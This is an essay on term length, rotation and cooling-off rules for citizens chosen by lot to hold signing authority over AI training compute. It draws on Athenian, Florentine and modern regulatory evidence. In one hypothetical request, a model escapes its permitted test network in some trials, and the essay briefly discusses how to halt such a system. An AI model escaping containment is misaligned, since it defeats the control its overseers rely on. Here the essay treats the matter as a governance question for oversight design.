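# Term length and rotation for citizen holders of AI compute authority

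## What citizen keyholders would do and why their term matters

Training an advanced AI model takes a large cluster of specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, working together for weeks or months. Compute authority is the legal or technical power to permit, refuse or stop the use of such a cluster. At present it lies mostly with whoever owns the machines. Some proposals for governing AI would split it among several people, called keyholders, whose approvals the cluster would need, so that nobody could use the power alone. Some keyholders might be ordinary citizens chosen by lottery, much as jurors are (a method called sortition). Somebody would then have to decide how long they serve, how new members replace them, and what work they may take afterwards. These rules matter more for keyholders than for an advisory panel, because a keyholder's approval is worth a great deal of money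 to a company that wants its training run to go ahead, and blocking the run may be worth as much to a competitor.

### Why anyone can control a cluster

AI models are hard to police because they are software, but AI chips are easier. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons. Large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that some steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips by performance.

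Keyholders would have more control over training than over use, and the most control over the decision made before training starts. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful. Nobody can easily prove to a rival that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

Control over computing power also becomes less effective with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end of that range, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years, a fairly ordinary term of office. But the largest training runs are still growing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, estimates that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.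 Keyholders would therefore probably keep receiving requests, but the runs they control might account for a smaller share of the danger.

### How a k-of-n rule works

*Computing Power* described a shared "start switch" for training runs. Manufacturers would modify the chips so that a job begins only when every required party has signed it cryptographically. The idea is speculative, by the paper's own account, and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, but it has a precedent in nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a related idea, in which developers would split a model's parameters among several parties so that nobody could easily run it alone.

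Unanimity is one case of a more general threshold rule. If n is the number of keyholders and k is the number who must approve, the smallest group that can block an approval by refusing has n − k + 1 members. In a body of 12 where eight must sign to start a run, that group is five, because if only four refuse, the other eight can still sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of how states might share control of AI chips, gives n − k, which is one too few. Raising the threshold to ten shrinks the blocking group to three, and at twelve any single member can stop a run. For any k, raising the threshold to make approvals harder to buy also reduces the number of members someone must bribe to block a run.

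The counts overstate how many members an outsider has to capture. A member is captured when they come to serve an outside interest, whether through bribes, threats, favours or familiarity. If a bad run needs eight votes and six members would honestly have approved it, the outsider has to capture only two others. Capturing a single member matters most when the vote is close, and an outsider who can predict a close vote knows which members to target.

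The purpose of the signatures also matters. Aarne and Petrie mostly consider signatures on new restrictions, and they note that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant party sets the tolerance of the whole system, since it can veto any rule it dislikes. Signatures on training runs instead grant permission, so under unanimity the most cautious keyholder decides. *Computing Power* warns of this concentration of power in each veto holder, and of well-meant vetoes that block the progress they were supposed to protect.

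### How far the hardware has got

Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative, and rated multiparty control of training runs, the one that matters most here, as speculative. No prototype exists. Ansari's open questions include how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, and how to choose the signatories.

Off-switches inside the chip are one step higher, among the mechanisms that still need research and development. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. When the chip powers on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence that works only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by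 one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Petrie chose a switch that needs constant renewal because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that somebody has hidden and shielded.

Petrie suggests a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the signing keys. How those parties should decide is outside the paper's scope. In *Part II*, from the same series as the study of states, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work.

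A citizen panel set up sooner would have to rely on law. Ansari rates physical inspection and a cloud provider's power to cut off a customer as deployable now, so a statute could bar operators from starting a large run without eight signatures, and inspectors and cloud providers could enforce it. This lock would be weaker, but the panel would still have authority over compute, and the question of who holds the keys and for how long would be the same.

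### Approving, refusing and stopping

When approval requires signatures from a fixed number of members, a member who is ill, unreachable or not yet appointed has the same effect as one who objects. If four seats are empty in a body that needs 8 of 12 signatures, all eight remaining members must agree, which gives each of them a veto that nobody intended. This is one reason why replacing members is more than an administrative task.

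Stopping a run in an emergency is harder to fit into the scheme. Keyholders could withhold the next licence, but Petrie wants licences to last for days so that a broken network does not shut down honest users, and days may be too long. They could instead order the operator to cut the power, which works if they know where the chips are and the operator obeys. Even then, the system may also be running outside the cluster, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one instance of a system stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too.

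It is also unclear how many people should have to agree to a stop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require multilateral authorisation before anyone throttles chips or revokes licences, because a government or vendor might otherwise use the power against competitors. Aarne and Petrie sketch an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running, so stopping it requires all of them to withhold their licences. Both arrangements protect against a malicious stop but are slow in a real emergency. A panel could instead let, say, three members order a halt that lapses after 48 hours unless eight confirm it. An outsider would then need the cooperation of only three members to cause a short, expensive interruption, a risk that may or may not be worth accepting.

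### One request

Suppose a keyholder has a week to decide whether a company may use 100,000 chips for ten weeks to train the successor to a model it already sells. An outside auditor reports that the current model left its permitted test network in 3 of 400 trials. The company has since changed the model and reports no escapes in 200 further trials. In a sealed annex, an official adds that a foreign laboratory is about to start a similar run.

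The second set of trials is less reassuring than it sounds, because 200 trials would come out clean about 22% of the time even if the change had not lowered the rate of escape. A member who has seen a dozen such files might think to ask for more trials, but a member in their first month might not, and might not know what to ask or whom to ask. *Computing Power* raised a further difficulty for any holder of a vote. They need the relevant facts about a run, but some of those facts are commercially or personally sensitive, so other people must select what goes into the file.

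### The trade-off

A new member needs time to learn before they can judge a compute request independently. During this learning period, the member relies on staff, longer-serving colleagues, or the company's own explanation, so whoever writes the summary partly decides the member's vote. A longer term leaves more months of independent judgement after the learning period ends.

A longer term also gives outsiders more time to influence a keyholder. An outsider needs time to find out who holds the seat, learn what that person owes, wants or fears, get close, and make an offer the person won't report. That effort is more worthwhile when the keyholder has five years left to serve than when they have a few months. Familiarity can also sway a member without anyone intending it. A member who has met the same company's engineers every quarter for years may have come to like them and see things their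 way.

The choice of term length is mainly a trade-off between exposure and skill, but short terms create exposure too. They send more people through the office. Each new member gives outsiders another chance to find someone weak, and later becomes another former member who knows secrets. Members' skills also go out of date. *Computing Power* recommends that regulators review their controls at least once a year because the technology changes so quickly, so some of what a member learns in the first year will be wrong by the fourth.

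Members learn more from making decisions than from time in office. Petrie's calculation is based on two licences per block per day. No citizen could weigh each one, so routine licences would have to follow automatically from some larger approval. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a signed update to the rules, which lasts three months. At that rate, a member with a one-year term would take part in about four approvals.

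The best term for a particular panel depends on how fast its members' exposure grows and how fast their skill does. Both are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between bribery and honest mistakes.

### The choices inside "term length"

Debates about term length often conflate several rules. Term length sets when a seat opens, while renewal rules set whether the same member can hold it again. Renewal rules affect behaviour well before the term ends. A two-year term renewable once and a four-year term without renewal allow the same maximum service, but under the first rule a member has a reason to please whoever decides on the second term. Filling every seat by a fresh lottery would remove that reason.

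Rotation is the regular replacement of members as their terms end. If all twelve members join on the same date, they are all novices at the same time, and an outsider who wants to exploit their inexperience can wait for that month. With staggered terms, only some of the seats change hands at a time. Four cohorts of three, spaced further apart than the learning period, would never leave more than three novices in office. If decisions require 8 of the 12 members, three novices cannot block one that the other nine support. The drawback is that a staggered body never replaces all its members at once, so bad habits or a captured clique can outlast any one member.

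Handover is the transfer of keys and duties from the departing member to the new one, and the hardware complicates it. Petrie's design fixes the authoriser's public keys in the circuit when the factory makes the chip, and Aarne and Petrie's does so at assembly. Petrie's calculations assume five years of use, so a chip could still be in use after several keyholders have left. The key fixed in the chip therefore cannot be a citizen's personal key. The system needs an intermediary, such as a secured signing device that holds the permanent key and releases a signature only when eight current members present their credentials. Handover would then mean cancelling one credential and issuing another, but whoever administers the device would have a power that the members' term limits do not restrict.

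Finally, a cooling-off rule bans former members from serving again or taking certain jobs for a set time. Without one, a shorter term may do little to prevent bribery, because a company can pay for a member's vote by hiring them two years later.

### Why the evidence comes from other offices

Nobody seems to have given ordinary citizens this power yet. A short search of the web and research preprints found only proposals, though it excluded news and could have missed a recent experiment. The published schemes for shared control name other keyholders. *Computing Power* lists regulators, auditors and an international body, while Aarne and Petrie list states and possibly large companies. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) describes a wider gap, the absence of any democratic body with authority over the principles that govern how AI behaves. The AI councils proposed in 2026,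 such as the People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026), concern those principles. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz 2026) perhaps comes closest to the hardware, applying lessons from citizens' assemblies to the places where companies build data centres.

Most citizens' assemblies only advise. *Living constitutions* (2026) distinguishes asking citizens for input from giving them binding authority, and warns against conflating the two. Keyholders have binding authority, since the run cannot lawfully start without enough signatures. Few people would bother to bribe a member of a panel that a minister can ignore, so advisory bodies probably provide more evidence about learning than about capture. Better comparisons for capture are offices whose holders could permit, block or expose something that other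 people cared about a great deal: Athenian officials, Japanese citizens who review prosecutors' decisions, overseers of American intelligence agencies, auditors, and the people who hold cryptographic keys for the internet's naming system.

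## Athens: one-year offices and a one-day keyholder

Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, from ordinary citizens, for a year at a time. Citizens here means free men of Athenian parentage; women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve. One office, whose holder kept the keys to the state's treasuries, lasted a night and a day. The main description of these offices is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or his pupils finished between 328 and 322 BC. *The Athenian Boule* (Rhodes, 1968) compares it with inscriptions and courtroom speeches to work out how the city's Council operated in practice.

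### The Council of 500

The Council prepared business for the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens that made the major decisions, and it supervised most of the city's officials. Each of the ten tribes supplied fifty councillors, chosen by lot and all aged thirty or over. They served for a year, met every day except holidays, and could serve at most twice in a lifetime.

Five hundred people were too many to be on duty all the time, so each tribe's fifty took a turn as the presiding committee for a tenth of the year. The first four turns lasted 36 days and the other six lasted 35, making a lunar year of 354 days. A fresh lottery picked the next tribe each time, so nobody knew which fifty would preside next until the ninth turn, when only one tribe remained.

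Rhodes thinks Athens probably set the limit at two terms because it struggled to find 500 new councillors every year, rather than to let good ones return. The pay was poor, at five obols a day in the 320s, when an unskilled labourer could earn nine. Rhodes can list only about seventeen men who seem to have served twice in the fourth century, though the records are far from complete.

A shortage of candidates also weakens a lottery. Several leading politicians sat on the Council in years that mattered to them, including Demosthenes in 347/6, when Athens made peace with Philip of Macedon. Rhodes argues that they must have chosen to stand and then had luck in the draw or few competitors, unless somebody rigged it. Aristotle reports that the local districts used to sell some of the offices they were supposed to fill by lot, so the city moved most of those draws to the tribes but left the Council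 seats with the districts.

### A night and a day with the keys

Each day, the presiding fifty chose one of their members by lot as chairman. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that housed the treasures and public records. He had to stay in the Tholos, a round building next to the council house, with a third of the fifty. His term lasted a night and a day, much shorter than the two-month offices of Florence, and he could never hold the post again.

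A year of 354 days needed 354 different chairmen, so about 71% of the 500 councillors held the post. Over thirty years, more than 10,000 men held it. Rhodes collects estimates of the fourth-century citizen body that range from about 20,000 to 30,000. Hansen (2006) describes the number as still in dispute, but former keyholders were common on any of these estimates.

The draw made it hard to bribe the chairman for a particular day. At the first draw of a turn, an outsider who had bribed one of the fifty had a 1 in 50 chance of seeing him chosen. Nobody could serve twice, so the odds for a man not yet drawn rose to 1 in 15 by the last draw of a 36-day turn. But an outsider who could use the keys on any day could bribe three of the fifty at the start and be about 98% sure that at least one of them would get the keys. A very short random term therefore protects a decision with a fixed date, such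 as a compute panel's vote on one company's training run, much better than it protects something worth stealing at any time, such as a signing credential.

The colleagues in the Tholos would have made a theft harder to hide. According to Aristotle, the chairman chose them himself, so he could have picked his friends, but he may have had only three ready-made groups to choose from. Many surviving lists of members follow a rough division into thirds, and Rhodes infers that most tribes had a customary way of splitting their fifty members.

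The Athenian who held the keys for one day served on the Council for a year, so he usually had some experience when his turn came. He might have attended months of daily meetings, or none if his tribe presided first and his name came up at once. Term lengths usually cover both the time a member spends learning the work and the time he holds the keys, but Athens separated the two. A compute panel could do the same, with members who serve for a year or more and a lottery that decides who holds the credentials on a given day.

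The chairman also had little to decide. The presiding fifty could not authorise payments from the public treasuries without a vote of the Assembly. In earlier years the chairman also ran meetings of the Council and Assembly, but even then he had to take account of his colleagues' views when a problem arose, as Rhodes shows from the trial of the generals who commanded at the sea battle of Arginusae in 406 BC.

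Sometime between 403/2 and 378/7 the Athenians gave the job of running meetings to a new board of nine. The chairman drew its members by lot for each meeting, one from each tribe that was not presiding. Some historians see this as an attack on a committee that had grown too powerful. Rhodes thinks it more likely that the work needed to be shared, perhaps because a new naval alliance had brought a permanent council of allies to Athens.

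The Athenians used both chairmen when they consulted the oracle at Delphi about some sacred land. The chairman of the nine rolled up two pieces of tin, each with a different proposal on it, and shook them in a bronze jar. He drew one for a gold jar, and the other went into a silver jar. The keyholder then sealed the jars with the public seal, and the god was to choose between them, so neither chairman had a say in the answer.

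Terms this short did not end suspicion. The politician Aeschines included the board of nine in a general charge of corruption at the start of one of his speeches. About 337 the orator Hyperides attacked a proposal to honour one such board, which had allowed a vote on an illegal motion in favour of Macedon. Accusations by political enemies are weak evidence of bribery, but they suggest that Athenians thought a man could be corrupt even in an office he held for only a day.

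### Checks before, during and after office

Athens surrounded its short terms with so many other protections that it is difficult to say how much the short terms achieved by themselves.

Every official, whether elected or chosen by lot, faced a scrutiny before taking office. The outgoing Council examined the incoming one, and a man it rejected could appeal to a court. Aristotle lists the questions for the nine archons, who were senior magistrates. The examiners asked who a candidate's parents and grandparents were, where his family tomb was, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on the required military campaigns. None of the questions tested his ability to do the job. The examiners then invited accusations from anyone present. They voted even if nobody spoke, in case a dishonest candidate had got rid of his accusers beforehand. Rhodes suspects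 that loyalty counted for more than the formal requirements, and that a man without alert enemies could get around those requirements.

The city also drew deputies to replace councillors who died or failed the scrutiny. A deputy for every seat would have required a thousand eligible men a year, and Rhodes doubts that the city regularly drew that many. Deputies would matter more on a compute panel, where an empty seat has the same effect as a refusal.

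Many routine offices were held by boards of ten, with one man from each tribe. The Council watched as the ten treasurers of Athena took charge of the goddess's statue, the figures of Victory and the temple money. The ten receivers of public revenue shared out what had come in, read the allocations to the Council the next day, and asked whether anyone knew of any malpractice. Aristotle thought that money and influence corrupt small bodies more easily than large ones.

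In at least one case, the Athenians did not trust a large body with a one-year term. The Council used to choose the plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe that the city gave to Athena. Aristotle says it lost both jobs to a jury drawn by lot because people thought it had shown favouritism. Jurors learned only on the day which court they would sit in. Even the man who hung up their name tickets was chosen by lot each time, in case a permanent one tampered with the results. Public contracts are perhaps the closest Athenian match for compute requests, since private parties stood to gain from a favourable decision. The Council's loss of these jobs is the best evidence from Athens that a year can be long enough for capture, although Aristotle records only what people believed and does not blame the length of the term.

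Ten times a year, ten auditors drawn from the Council examined officials' accounts, and the Assembly voted on whether officials should stay in their posts. At the end of the term, everyone who had held an office submitted accounts to another board of ten auditors, who brought the accounts before a jury. A man convicted of embezzling or taking bribes paid ten times the sum. If the jury cleared an official, any citizen still had three days to bring a further charge. An examiner from each tribe sat by the statue of the tribe's hero during market hours to receive these charges.

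The Council also faced an audit as a body. A Council that passed could expect a reward, apparently a gold crown, but only if it had built the required warships. A body that lasts a year has little reason to finish a slow job, and the reward gave the Council a reason to do so. In the 350s councillors asked for the reward while they were still in office. By the 320s, Rhodes notes, the Assembly could vote on it only after their year was over.

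### Offices that lasted longer

A few offices broke the usual pattern, though not all in the same way.

| Office in the 320s BC | Selection | Term | Repeat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the presiding fifty | Lot | A night and a day | Never |
| Councillor | Lot | One year | One more term |
| Treasurer of Athena | Lot | One year | None |
| Commissioner of the Games | Lot | Four years | None |
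| General | Election | One year | No limit |
| Treasurer of the military fund | Election | Disputed | Disputed |

Athens obtained experienced generals by dropping the ban on repeat service, while keeping their term at one year. The Assembly elected the ten generals and could re-elect them as often as it liked; Pericles served fifteen years running. They faced a vote of confidence in each tenth of the year. A general who lost the vote went on trial, and returned to his post if the jury acquitted him. The chance of re-election gave generals a reason to please the voters. Whether it also led to more corruption is hard to tell. According to *From the Whole Citizen Body*, a study of election and lot at Athens, little evidence survives of how elections worked and even less of malpractice in them.

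Other long terms had little to do with skill. The ten commissioners of the Games were chosen by lottery and served for four years, longer than almost any other official. They ran the Panathenaea, Athena's festival, and their term probably matched its cycle, since the city held it on a grand scale every fourth year. Until the 360s, the chief clerk, who kept the public documents, was a councillor who served for about five weeks. After that he came from outside the Council and served for a year. The longer term doesn't seem to have been meant to secure a more skilled clerk, since by Aristotle's time the city had stopped electing him and used a lottery. Rhodes attributes the change to administrative convenience and a wish to share out the work.

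Term lengths are hardest to establish for the financial offices. By the 320s the Assembly elected the treasurer of the military fund and the commissioners of the theoric fund, which paid for citizens' festival attendance and many public works. Aristotle says they served from one Panathenaea to the next. The festival was held every year, with a grander version every fourth year, so the phrase could mean a term of one year or four. Historians also disagree about when new treasurers of Athena took office. Marcaccini (2015), in *The Treasurers of Athena in the Late 5th Century B.C*, argues that from 433/2 BC their terms followed the Council's year instead of the festival.

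It is also unclear whether the elected treasurers could serve again. Aristotle's general rule allows repeat service only in military posts and on the Council, but Rhodes sees no reason to doubt that one man could win the theoric office repeatedly, at least until Hegemon's law weakened the office in about 336. In a later essay, Rhodes suggests that the Athenians elected the military treasurer by analogy with other military officers, then modelled the theoric post on his. If so, they may have started electing treasurers by copying the army's rules, without any particular judgement about financial skill.

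Whatever the original reason for electing treasurers, their skill and long service changed who controlled the money. In Rhodes' account, the Council's power over finance had come from information, because each board of ten saw one part of the system and only the Council saw all of it. From the middle of the fourth century the elected treasurers had the same overview, and they could stay in office while the councillors changed every year, so control gradually shifted towards them.

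The most powerful of these men was Lycurgus. The ancient biography *Lycurgus* describes him as treasurer for three periods of four years, though nobody knows the title of his office. A law, perhaps Hegemon's, barred anyone from holding some post of this kind for more than four years. Lycurgus is said to have got round it after his first four years by running the finances through a friend. Rhodes thinks that the results justified the shift to experienced men. He may well be right, but the story is also an early example of a man keeping his influence after a term limit took away his title.

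The idea that Athens allowed longer terms where skill mattered is therefore about half right. Athens let a few able people stay on in war and later in finance, though in finance it then tried to limit them. Its other long terms have more ordinary explanations.

On a compute panel with one-year terms, power could drift in the same way towards the staff who run the signing device or write the summaries. Athens also had permanent staff, in low-ranking roles. A public slave kept the Council's records of contracts and stayed on when a new Council of 500 took office.

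### What does not carry over

New Athenian councillors already knew much of the Council's business. The historian A. W. Gomme, whom Rhodes quotes, estimated that at any time a quarter to a third or more of the citizens over thirty had served on the Council. He concluded that the average councillor knew little more than the average citizen. Rhodes thinks Gomme went too far, because few of those citizens had served recently and only the men in office knew the current situation. On either view, a new councillor had probably sat in the Assembly and heard arguments about ships, taxes and the price of grain. Hardly anyone drawn for a compute panel will have read a safety test report. Modern councils chosen by lot have the same problem with technical subjects. So the ease with which Athens replaced 500 councillors a year is poor evidence that a compute panel could manage with one-year terms.

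The audits also depended on sums that could be counted. A jury could fine an official ten times the amount he had stolen or taken in bribes, and that penalty might also work for keyholders who take bribes. But when a keyholder honestly approves a dangerous run, no money is missing from the accounts. The harm may appear years later or in another country, or it may never appear.

Physical keys were simple to hand over because the chairman no longer had them afterwards, unless he had made copies. A digital secret is much easier to copy, and daily rotation would expose it to 354 people a year. The panel could cancel each credential the next day, but the member would still know anything they had read in a confidential file.

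The biggest difference is that the chairman guarded a door for an Assembly of thousands, which had already decided what should come out, while a compute keyholder has to make the decision. Somebody who serves for a day cannot handle a request that takes a week to read. The chairman's nearest equivalent on a compute panel would be the person who looks after the signing device overnight, who need not have a vote.

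## Cooling-off rules from Florence to modern regulators

A cooling-off rule can ban former officeholders from returning to the post or from working for the people they oversaw. A compute panel could adopt either ban without the other. Athens never let the chairman who kept its keys hold the post again, and Florence relied on bans on return for much of its history as a republic. But a ban on return does not stop an outsider from rewarding someone after they leave, which requires a job ban. The best evidence on job bans comes from American regulators.

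### Two-month governments in Florence

From 1328, Florence drew its highest officials by lot. After a reform in 1343, eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice governed the city for two months at a time. They proposed laws and discussed them with two advisory colleges, one of twelve men who served for three months and one of sixteen who served for four. Together the three bodies had 150 places to fill every year, in a city of around 50,000 people.

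Florence's draw was less open than the Athenian one, as Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview* explains. Roughly every five years, a special commission voted on the eligible guild members. Slips with the approved names went into leather bags, which were kept in a locked chest in the church of Santa Croce. At each election, officials brought the chest to the government palace and drew slips until they had filled every place.

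A man whose name came out of the bag might still not serve. He faced a *divieto*, or ban, if he had held office too recently, and relatives of office-holders faced shorter bans. He might also be out of the city, behind with his taxes, under age or dead. The Florentines recorded him as "seen" when officials drew his name, and as "seated" only if he took office. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of Zanobi Strozzi, whose name was in the bags in 1431, when he was 19 and too young to serve. Officials drew his name for high office only once, 41 years later, and he did not take his seat even then, so bribing him in 1431 would have gained little.

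Two months was too short for the priors to learn the city's foreign affairs, so much of the working knowledge stayed with the chancery, the office that wrote the government's letters. Coluccio Salutati was chancellor from 1375 until his death in 1406, during which more than 180 sets of priors held office.

### How the Medici ruled without holding office

In September 1433 the ruling group in Florence banished Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family. A year later a new set of priors took office, and within a month a commission created with their support had recalled him. Short terms had allowed the city's politics to reverse quickly. Cosimo and his heirs then dominated Florence for sixty years, though they seldom held office themselves and the two-month terms and bans on return continued.

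They had little need to, because they could influence whose names went into the bags. After Cosimo's return, the city held a new vote on candidates and made up new bags. Officials called *accoppiatori* could also preselect the candidates for a draw, a method that dates from the 1340s, before the Medici came to power. From about 1387 the group in power also kept a small separate bag for the names of men it trusted, and half of the major guilds' priors came from it. The registers suggest that these men were carefully chosen, because officials drew fewer names from the small bag than from the general one before they found a man who could serve. There was no point in preselecting people whom a ban would disqualify.

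*A History of Florence, 1200-1575*, a review in Reviews in History of John Najemy's book, reports that Nicolai Rubinstein, who wrote the main study of the Medici's electoral controls, saw their government as elite rule rather than a popular alternative to the oligarchy before it. Najemy had earlier traced how the electoral system developed in the fourteenth century. Florence later reversed its approach to term length. In 1502, eight years after expelling the Medici, it elected a Standard-bearer of Justice for life in the hope of steadier government.

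For a compute panel, a ban on return would make little difference if the lottery covered a whole country, because hardly anyone would be drawn twice anyway. It matters more if the pool is small. Keyholders would read confidential files, so a government would probably want to check their backgrounds and, for convenience, might keep a list of citizens who had already passed. If the list had 100 names and a twelve-seat panel replaced six members a year, a lifetime ban on return would use up the list in about 15 years. Long before then, the people who decide whom to clear would have much the same power as the *accoppiatori*.

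A safer order is to draw names from the whole population first and check only the people drawn. The panel could also publish how many people it drew and how many took their seats, and explain the difference. Florence kept a register of this information, which is how historians can still detect the preselection.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied it at the US patent office, where many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. They matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them, then used public lists of licensed patent practitioners to identify the firms that later hired those examiners.

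Patent examiners who left to join a firm had approved its applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those of other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6%. The lower figures come from comparisons that adjust for each examiner's leniency and each firm's success rate. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick the easy ones. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that weaker applications were approved.

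The examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but did not. Their grant rates were 6.2 to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Colleagues who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. This pattern could arise without any secret deal, because an examiner who would like to work in Chicago has a reason not to annoy law firms there.

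A keyholder could be in the same position with the whole AI industry. A ban on joining only the companies whose requests the keyholder had decided would therefore be too narrow, and it would not cover a competitor that wanted those requests refused. The ban should also include the industry's law firms and consultants, since nearly all the departing examiners joined law firms rather than the companies whose inventions they had examined.

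Term length affects how strong this temptation is. A member with a one-year term may be thinking about their next job during most of their votes, while a member with four years left can put off thinking about it. Citizens chosen by lot have an advantage because many already have jobs. If the law required employers to hold those jobs open, as US law does for military reservists, fewer members would need to impress prospective employers.

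Citizens are also less employable in the industry than patent examiners, who have technical degrees and know how the office works. A law firm has an innocent reason to hire an examiner, but an AI company would find it harder to explain giving a retired bus driver a highly paid advisory post six months after a close vote.

### Do job bans change decisions?

American federal law bars senior officials, for one year after they leave, from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. They may still join a company they regulated and advise it behind the scenes. The ban applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, and this makes its effects easier to measure.

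If officials value a future job in the industry, some will probably try to keep their pay just below that figure. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for this pattern in federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. They found significant clusters of salaries just under the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies accept about $6,400 less in pay to avoid the ban.

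The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was exempt from the ban until 2013. Its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Lawyers above the threshold, who now faced the ban, also took more enforcement action. This is the most useful result for a compute panel because it shows people changing their official decisions, as well as their careers, when a future job becomes less valuable.

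The size of the effect is much less certain, because the research project's estimates changed a lot within one year. In a July 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 31% of staff responded and gave up 15% of their potential pay. The October version gives 49% and 7.4%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a talk that April, gives 32% and 5%.

The October version also models other rules, and estimates that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7%. The effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by staying under the threshold. A panel should not let its members avoid a ban in a similar way. If its ban applied only to people who had served a full year, some members might resign after eleven months.

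State utility regulators provide a second test. American states passed revolving-door laws at different times, and Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, used this variation to look for changes in electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. If regulators had been favoring power companies to please future employers, prices should have fallen once the laws took effect. Household and commercial prices did not change significantly. Industrial prices were 5 to 9% lower for the first four years, but the effect then disappeared.

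Even the temporary fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the four yearly estimates are statistically significant, and industrial prices in these states already seem to have been 3 to 4% lower before the laws, though that difference could be chance. Law and Long suggest two reasons the effect faded. Power companies have thin margins, so regulators eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. The companies may also have found other ways to exert influence, such as lobbying or campaign contributions. An AI company that could not hire former keyholders would have the same incentive to find other ways to influence decisions.

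### The British committee that could only advise

Until 2025, former British ministers and senior officials who wanted a new job had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments for advice. The advice had no legal force, and the committee could not punish anyone who ignored it. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, its former chair, told MPs in June 2025 that the committee was "next to useless".

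The government closed the committee on 13 October 2025 and divided its work. The prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission deals with senior officials. The rules stayed the same, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. Former ministers may not lobby the government for two years and must seek advice on any job they want to take in that time. The most senior civil servants must normally wait three months before starting outside work.

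The main new penalty is repayment of severance, which is usually three months' salary. The cabinet minister Pat McFadden (2025) announced that former ministers who seriously breach the job rules should repay it, but the Institute for Government points out that nobody can force them to without new legislation. A keyholder ban would need a statute from the start, because a panel member chosen by lot has no party or political career that public criticism could damage.

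Under the British reform, the commission that regulates civil service recruitment now also advises senior officials when they leave, and McFadden expects this to make the restrictions clearer to people thinking of joining. This is worth copying for citizen panels, where the office that runs the lottery could explain the job ban to each person before they agree to serve.

### Who would refuse to serve

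The main objection to job bans is that they put off able people. Tabakovic and Wollmann make this point and warn that their results do not, on their own, justify restricting where examiners may work. Some talented people might never join the patent office if they could not leave for a law firm, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) describes a related argument, that regulators who move to companies help those companies obey the law, and that the chance of moving encourages strict enforcement. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite some support for the claim about enforcement, in research showing that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission tended to hire its harsher prosecutors.

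Evidence on how many people a ban deters is mixed. The model in *Closing the Revolving Door* predicts that a two-year ban would reduce the supply of federal staff by only 0.13%. Law and Long found a much larger difference among 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners barred by law from later working on their old cases served about 3.2 fewer years (the average for the whole group was 6.6) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. The sample is small, and states with strict laws may differ in other ways. A separate study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise.

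A lottery weakens this objection without removing it. Nobody applies for the job, so a ban cannot reduce the number of applicants, and the term ends on a fixed date regardless of the member's wishes. But people can decline when their names come up. A pensioner loses little by promising not to work for an AI company, while a 28-year-old programmer, a statistician or a network engineer may lose a great deal. A strict ban would tend to remove the people who would learn the job fastest and leave the panel older and less technical than the public.

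Paying former members during the ban would reduce that loss. Private employers do something similar when they keep departing staff on salary for a few months to stop them from joining a competitor. The British severance payment is a rough public equivalent, though ministers receive it whether or not they have a job offer to turn down.

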